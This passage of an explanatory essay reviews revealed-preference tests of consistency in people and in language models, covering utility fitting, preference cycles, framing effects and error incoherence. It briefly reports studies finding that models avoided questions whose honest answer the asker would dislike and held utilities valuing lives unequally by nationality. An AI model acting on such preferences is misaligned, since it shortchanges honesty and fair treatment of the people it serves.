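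| New estimates each time, each within $e$ | If the best option always leads by more than $2e$ | Only if options differ by more than $2e$ | Same bounds as for fixed estimates | If errors are independent and average zero, and she averages more and more estimates | If remembering costs more than estimating again |
| Estimates with the Bayesian correction | If the information determines the best option | Yes, while her information stays the same | Best average result from the same information, if the assumed distributions are right | If information keeps coming and she hasn't ruled out the truth | If the correction is worth its cost |
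| One large sample, reused | If the sample is accurate enough to identify the best option | Yes, with the sample's proportions as probabilities | Within $2e$ with high probability, if she can draw correct samples and score every option | If the sample keeps growing | If sampling more would cost more than it gains |
| One new sample per choice | Only if the outcome is certain | No, because choices vary at random | 2/3 right against 3/4 in Vul's case, with no useful bound if stakes are unequal | No, unless she draws more samples over time | If samples are slow and mistakes equally bad |
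| Exponential choice with information cost $\lambda$ | No, while $\lambda$ is above zero and options differ in value | Only on average, not in each choice | Loses at most $\lambda \ln(1/q(a^*))$ on average | If $\lambda$ falls to zero and $q(a^*)$ doesn't | If information is the only cost and has this form |
| Satisficing | If only the best options reach the threshold | With a fixed threshold and order, for options without risk | Loses at most $M-T$, if she takes the best when none reaches $T$ | If the threshold rises to the best available value | With independent offers, a known distribution and the right threshold |
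| Greedy rule | If her utility is additively separable | Not for a continuous utility in general | At least half the best value, with diminishing returns on product menus | No, because more time doesn't change its choice | If no better rule fits the time available |

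## What has been measured in people and in AI systems

Most of these methods work well only under conditions that an outside observer can't check. An economist who studies shoppers, or a researcher who studies language models, sees what they choose but usually doesn't know what they value. She can still test for as-if compliance, meaning that some utility function fits the choices. When she sets the goal, as in a packing problem, she can also measure how close the agent comes to the best result.

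### Testing for consistency without knowing the values

Suppose a shopper spends £10 on fruit every day. On Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £8, so Monday's purchase suggests that she prefers the first basket and Tuesday's suggests that she prefers the second. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both days' choices.

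She has broken what economists call the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference. One basket is revealed preferred to another if she bought it when she could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such purchases leads from the first to the second. The axiom says that she must then never buy the second basket when the first would have cost less than she spent. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases obeys the axiom exactly when the purchases maximise some utility function that increases with the quantity of goods. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a record passes this test, no other test of the same data can show that the shopper isn't maximising such a function.

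Two days of purchases are an easy test to pass, however. Someone who picked a random point on each day's budget line would contradict herself in only one case out of nine, because both points have to fall in the third of the line that the other day's budget also covers. Experimenters therefore use dozens of budgets, and almost everybody then contradicts themselves at least once. Experimenters measure how serious the contradictions are with Afriat's efficiency index. They count a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the other basket would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example it is 0.8, so we would have to shrink the shopper's budgets by 20% to make her choices consistent.

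Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even though the axiom fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly what the shopper spent. Other indices, which measure how much money a trader could extract from her, avoid this problem but can jump when her purchases change only slightly.

A perfect score doesn't show that an agent maximises expected utility, which also requires independence. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Removing an 89% chance of £1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain £1 million to prefer the 11% chance of it too. According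 to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), even these choices don't show which assumption has failed. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained them by keeping independence and dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of options.

### Dutch households

The largest of these experiments on people is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), which tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts with different prices. Participants knew that only one of the accounts would pay out and that both were equally likely to do so. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid each person what they had earned in it, at €0.25 a point.

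The efficiency index averaged 0.881 in the Dutch sample. It averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory experiment on 93 students and staff at Berkeley, even though those subjects faced a stricter test of 50 choices each. Within the Dutch sample, the index was 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger people, and 3.3 points lower for people on low incomes than for people on high incomes.

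A person can score high and still make obvious mistakes. Someone who puts all her points in the first account every time is perfectly consistent, as if only that account mattered to her, but she often pays more for a chance that is no better. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice to the record, with the accounts and their prices swapped. If heads and tails are equally likely, "2 on heads, 4 on tails" is the same gamble as "4 on heads, 2 on tails", so nobody should buy the more expensive one. Including the mirror images lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733. The lower figure is stronger evidence of error, because no attitude to risk can justify paying more for the same gamble.

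The scores also seem to reflect something that lasts beyond the experiment. Among 517 households, a one standard deviation higher score for the person who managed the finances was associated with 18% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and several other differences. Other versions of the analysis gave similar results, from 15% to 19%, but this correlation doesn't establish that higher scores cause greater wealth.

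The test can't explain the inconsistencies. Choi and colleagues list three possible causes: people make mistakes in calculating or carrying out their choices, they use rough rules because the best choice is too hard to work out, or their preferences change with something the experimenter doesn't observe. They also point out that a simple rule can make someone look more consistent than she is, in which case her choices reflect the rule rather than what she wants.

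### Hard problems or unusual tastes

Packing problems separate these causes better, since everyone has the same goal and complete information. In 2016, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave people problems like the one with ten items. They measured a problem's difficulty by how many items a person must place correctly before the value-per-weight shortcut can fill in the rest. In the ten-item example this number is three, which is the entire best pack, so the shortcut doesn't help. People found the best pack less often as difficulty rose. Tastes can't explain this, because people have no reason to like particular items more or less when a problem is harder for a computer.

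Measured by the value of what they packed, however, participants did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones, staying close to the best value even when they missed the best pack. Those who found the best pack often did so quickly but didn't seem to realise it, and people generally kept working long after the extra effort had stopped improving their results. This is understandable, because there is no known quick way to check that no other pack is worth more, even though it is easy to work out what a given pack is worth.

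In 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues tested whether people plan as well as their limits allow. Participants chose a route on a map whose rewards stayed hidden until they clicked on a location, and every click cost money. Because each step of planning was visible and had a known price, the researchers could calculate the best planning strategy and compare it with the clicks. People came broadly close to that strategy and adapted to the structure of each problem, and no single rule of thumb explained their behaviour as well. They also departed from the best strategy in systematic ways, possibly because of mental limits that the calculation left out. The result supports the resource-rational view of the mind, but clicking to reveal a number only stands in for thinking, so the experiment is more direct evidence that people use clicks sensibly than of how they think.

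The most disputed evidence concerns risk. People often value a 10% chance of $25 at more than the $2.50 it pays on average, and they often weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Economists usually treat both patterns as attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared such lotteries with riskless "mirrors". The mirror of the lottery above pays $2.50 for certain, but its description is about as complicated as the lottery's. According to the research methods blog Data Colada, people in five experiments valued lotteries and mirrors almost the same. Those who misvalued the mirrors most also showed the strongest anomalies with lotteries. Attitudes to risk can't explain how people value mirrors, because mirrors involve no risk.

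Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made mistakes on questions checking that they understood the task, and these participants produced the match between lotteries and mirrors. They also chose an option that was worse in every respect five to ten times as often as participants in previous studies. Oprea answered that the criticism targets claims he didn't make and doesn't address his argument that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, he adds that he wasn't rejecting prospect theory, the standard description of these anomalies, but asking what it describes.

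The critics' point seems strong against the bolder reading, that attitudes to risk are mostly calculation errors, because someone who misread the instructions may have thought the mirror was a lottery. The point is weaker against the modest reading, which has other support. Enke and Shubatt (2023) found that complexity makes choices between lotteries much noisier, and that it explains more of the estimated errors than the difference in value between the two options does.

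They add that such noise can look like caution. Suppose a person who cares only about average winnings answers 100 questions, and the lottery is the better option in 80 of them. If she errs 20% of the time, she will wrongly choose the safe option in 16 of those 80 questions and rightly choose it in 16 of the other 20. She will then have made 32 safe choices instead of 20, and an economist who ignored her errors would conclude that she dislikes risk.

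### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can ask language models as many questions as they can pay for. Andrews describes an early test, from 2023, in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets with an average efficiency index above 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments. The test used two goods and fairly few budgets, so GPT-3.5 had limited opportunity to make inconsistent choices.

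Most recent work builds on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked 23 AI models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers into a probability of preferring one outcome to the other, and fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The statistical model fitted the choices of more capable AI models better. Those AI models also agreed more closely with expected utility theory, in that their fitted utility for a lottery such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

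Preference cycles also became rare. Choosing at random between each pair of outcomes would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. However, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 0.5% would leave more than 100,000 cycles, and a trader would need only one to exploit the model.

Newer models give similar results in this kind of test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas, including animals and policy. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But offering the models their preferred outcomes as incentives didn't reliably improve their work. Mazeika and colleagues had also found a gap between rankings and behaviour. When a question allowed a free answer, the largest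 models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time.

Making the model do what it chooses can narrow this gap. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions or work tasks, and each model had to start on the one it picked. The models showed stable patterns that nobody seems to have intended. They tended to choose the shorter task more often when both were tedious, such as sorting words, than when both were creative, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. A designer who wanted an agent that maximises helpfulness would instead have a fairly consistent agent with a different utility function.

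Gambles with stated probabilities allow a stricter comparison, since there is a right answer for anyone who cares only about average winnings. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models took a gamble that was worth more, or less, on average than the sure alternative:

| Model | Took the gamble when it was worth more | Took it when it was worth less |
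|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% |

An expected utility maximiser may turn down favourable gambles if it dislikes risk. So the 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 needn't be a mistake by itself, but dislike of risk can't also explain why it took 11% of the unfavourable gambles. GPT-5-nano, a small model, follows the rule almost perfectly, but multiplying two numbers is easy. The earlier theorems concern problems in which the agent can't simply calculate the answer.

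The probabilities that language models state are also consistent in some ways and inconsistent in others. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested this law with 50 questions in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, and Mistral Large broke it 10% of the time. But when the probability should have moved steadily in one direction as some factor grew stronger, all five models tested reversed the direction in 28% to 33% of cases. The models may have learned the first law from its use as a textbook example.

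### When one ranking isn't enough

A utility function is fairly easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked whether a model's preferences carry over to altered versions of the options. Suppose a model prefers a treaty that protects a rare bird over a new museum. If it also prefers a stronger version of the treaty over the original, it should prefer the stronger treaty over the museum. If it picks the museum instead, its preferences form a cycle.

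One study took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making ladders of seven steps. Models compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A sequence passed if the model's preference for the ladder never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of sequences passed. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they ordered them correctly about 97% of the time, so they could tell which version was better, but their choices against the fixed alternatives often didn't reflect this.

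This standard is so strict that a model that picks one step in 11 of 20 trials and the next in 10 fails the whole sequence, though the difference could easily be chance. Ajayi and colleagues also report milder measures, by which most sequences do rise overall. Their results therefore don't refute the finding that models have preferences in a loose sense, but they do count against as-if compliance, which a single real reversal breaks. Results also varied by topic. With reasoning on, 89% of sequences about protecting life and species passed, compared with only 39% of those about personal freedom.

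Random error around one ranking can't explain all the inconsistency in language models' choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models with publicly available weights to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. If a model has one ranking with independent noise and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Such violations were too frequent for any single ranking with noise to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

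Their explanation is that a model switches between several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from many authors who disagreed. Three voters can produce a cycle in this way. If they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two out of three put A above B, two out of three put B above C, and two out of three put C above A. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied widely, from one for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. (In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five.)

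A mixture of rankings can't explain every pattern of choices. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so in any mixture the probabilities of those three choices add up to at most 2. A model that makes each choice 90% of the time has a total of 2.7, which no mixture can produce. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for this by asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model saw every pair from six sets of violations in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. A single ranking fitted 60% of the sets of choices if the model only had to follow it more than half the time, and 13% if it had to follow it at least 90% of the time. A mixture of rankings fitted 22%.

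The two studies are compatible, because a mixture of rankings can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly, and because the studies used different models. Together they make it doubtful that a language model is simply a committee of consistent agents. Wasson and colleagues read the models' choices from the probabilities of the first word, before any reasoning, so models that reason before answering might have done better.

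### Order, wording and setting

Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging each model's answers over all sets and both orders seemed to remove the problem. Four of the five models then each fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. Averaging can also make a bias towards the first option look like indifference, because a model that always picks the first option will pick each option half the time once we combine the two orders. This is a serious criticism of any study that combines the orders before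 it tests for consistency, as *Utility Engineering* does, because a user asks a question in only one order.

Other studies also find that models' choices depend on presentation as well as content. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that the models it studied nearly always respected transitivity, and preferred more money to less, but also reacted to features with no economic meaning. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options over ten time horizons. Renaming the options from a and b to x and y had little effect on most models at some horizons and a larger effect at others. The order of the options also mattered, and for the Claude models it mattered most at horizons of 20 to 50 years.

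Larger models are more robust to rewording, but *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews surveys of values in which every model reacted to paraphrases and to the order of the answers. Changing the context in which a model is working can matter more than rewording the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording produced a significant shift in 10% of comparisons, and changing the context did so in 37%. Andrews cites a finding that models obey the revealed-preference axiom less well after being told to act as a particular kind of expert.

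Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A model that plays a cautious adviser in one setting and a bold one in another could be following its instructions, so Andrews suggests testing consistency within a role. But an agent that follows a fixed decision theory should apply the same rule in every role. Extreme shifts are hard to defend on any view. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, took gambles almost exactly when they were worth more on average than the safe option. After a prompt told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds.

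The prices that models give also depend on the type of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments in several ways that should all reflect the same dollar value. None passed all the consistency checks. The disagreements were often large compared with the price, and some reversed which offer the model preferred. If someone used such a model to shop for them, what it bought could therefore depend on how they asked for the valuation.

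### Random errors and systematic ones

An agent who rereads a table of old estimates makes the same mistake every time, and one who estimates afresh makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the errors of language models divide between these two kinds. If a model answers the same question many times, then

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

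where the bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and the variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct number is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an error of 4, all of it variance. They call the share of variance in the total the error-incoherence, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

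Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning is partly a sign of a harder question, but when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual still had more random errors, although they were about as accurate.

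Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model erratic. A model may reason at length because it has already gone wrong and is searching for an answer. When Hägele and colleagues allowed more reasoning through the models' settings, accuracy improved and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be partly a symptom of confusion.

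In larger models, random error made up a smaller share of total error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise even when a model improves. If the squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and the variance, which measures random error, falls from 3 to 1, the total error drops from 12 to 2 while the variance's share doubles from 25% to 50%. Still, whether a model acts as if it follows a fixed decision theory depends on how random its errors are, and a model whose remaining errors are mostly random will give contradictory answers when it fails.

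Averaging several attempts reduces error because it divides the variance by the number of attempts, though it leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, variance makes up 80% of the error. Averaging 16 attempts cuts the variance to 0.25, or 20% of the remaining error. The researchers confirmed this pattern with up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. But they note that an agent acting in the world often can't take an action 16 times and average the results. Their definition of bias also requires a known correct answer, so their measurements provide little evidence about open-ended goals.

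### Newcomb-like questions

None of these tests shows which decision theory a model follows when something predicts its choices. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems. Some questions, such as what a given theory recommends, had answers that every decision theorist accepts, and others asked for the model's own view where theorists disagree. Views differed a good deal between models. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers leaned more towards evidential decision theory, and each model's views were fairly consistent across types of question.

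Those models are now old, and the pattern among them is only a correlation. The answer to a single problem also can't show which theory a model follows. For example, both evidential and functional decision theory recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Even answers that match one theory on every problem may come from discussions of these well-known puzzles in the model's training data. To find out what the model would do, we would have to place it among programs that actually predict its choices, with something at stake and no mention of Newcomb.

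### Whether ability or reasoning time brings consistency

There is some evidence that more capable models are more consistent, but it is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that cycles among preferences over questions were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Much of the weak models' inconsistency came from choosing an option for its position. Without the models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for work tasks. The result for work tasks could easily be due to chance, since it covered only 13 models. Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency did not rise steadily with model size. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full model, and they suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may make it more coherent.

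Reasoning before answering seems to help more reliably. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason first complied better with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, across several families and sizes. The ladders of Ajayi and colleagues mostly agree. This table gives the percentage of sequences that never fell:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
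| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

With reasoning switched on, the GPT models became much more consistent, two other models improved slightly, and GLM-4.5 got worse. The researchers changed the prompt when they switched reasoning on, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. The models improved least on the subjects where they had been most inconsistent, such as religion and personal freedom.

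More reasoning time is useful only if a model spends it where it helps most. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models sets of six problems (three easy, two medium and one hard) with a single computation budget for each set. The models divided it poorly, and general ability explained almost none of the variation in how much performance they lost as a result. The benchmark ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their built-in thinking switched off, so it may underrate them. Still, solving problems and deciding how long to work on each appear to be separate skills, as one would expect given how hard it is to calculate the best way to divide the time.

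Even a perfect score on all these tests would not guarantee that an agent follows a fixed decision theory. Suppose a model makes 3,000 choices without a single contradiction. By a standard statistical rule, we can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, if its future choices resemble the test. Over a million decisions, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times. If someone who wants the model to fail selects the problems, the test gives no bound on the failure rate, because that person will look for cases the sample missed. The experiments on order and setting suggest that such cases are easy to find.

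*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that revealed-preference results for language models depend on the prompt, the version and the subject, and should be treated as a diagnosis of a particular trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function. Consistency also doesn't determine what a model values. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Making its choices more consistent wouldn't correct that, and might only make it apply the same ratio more reliably.
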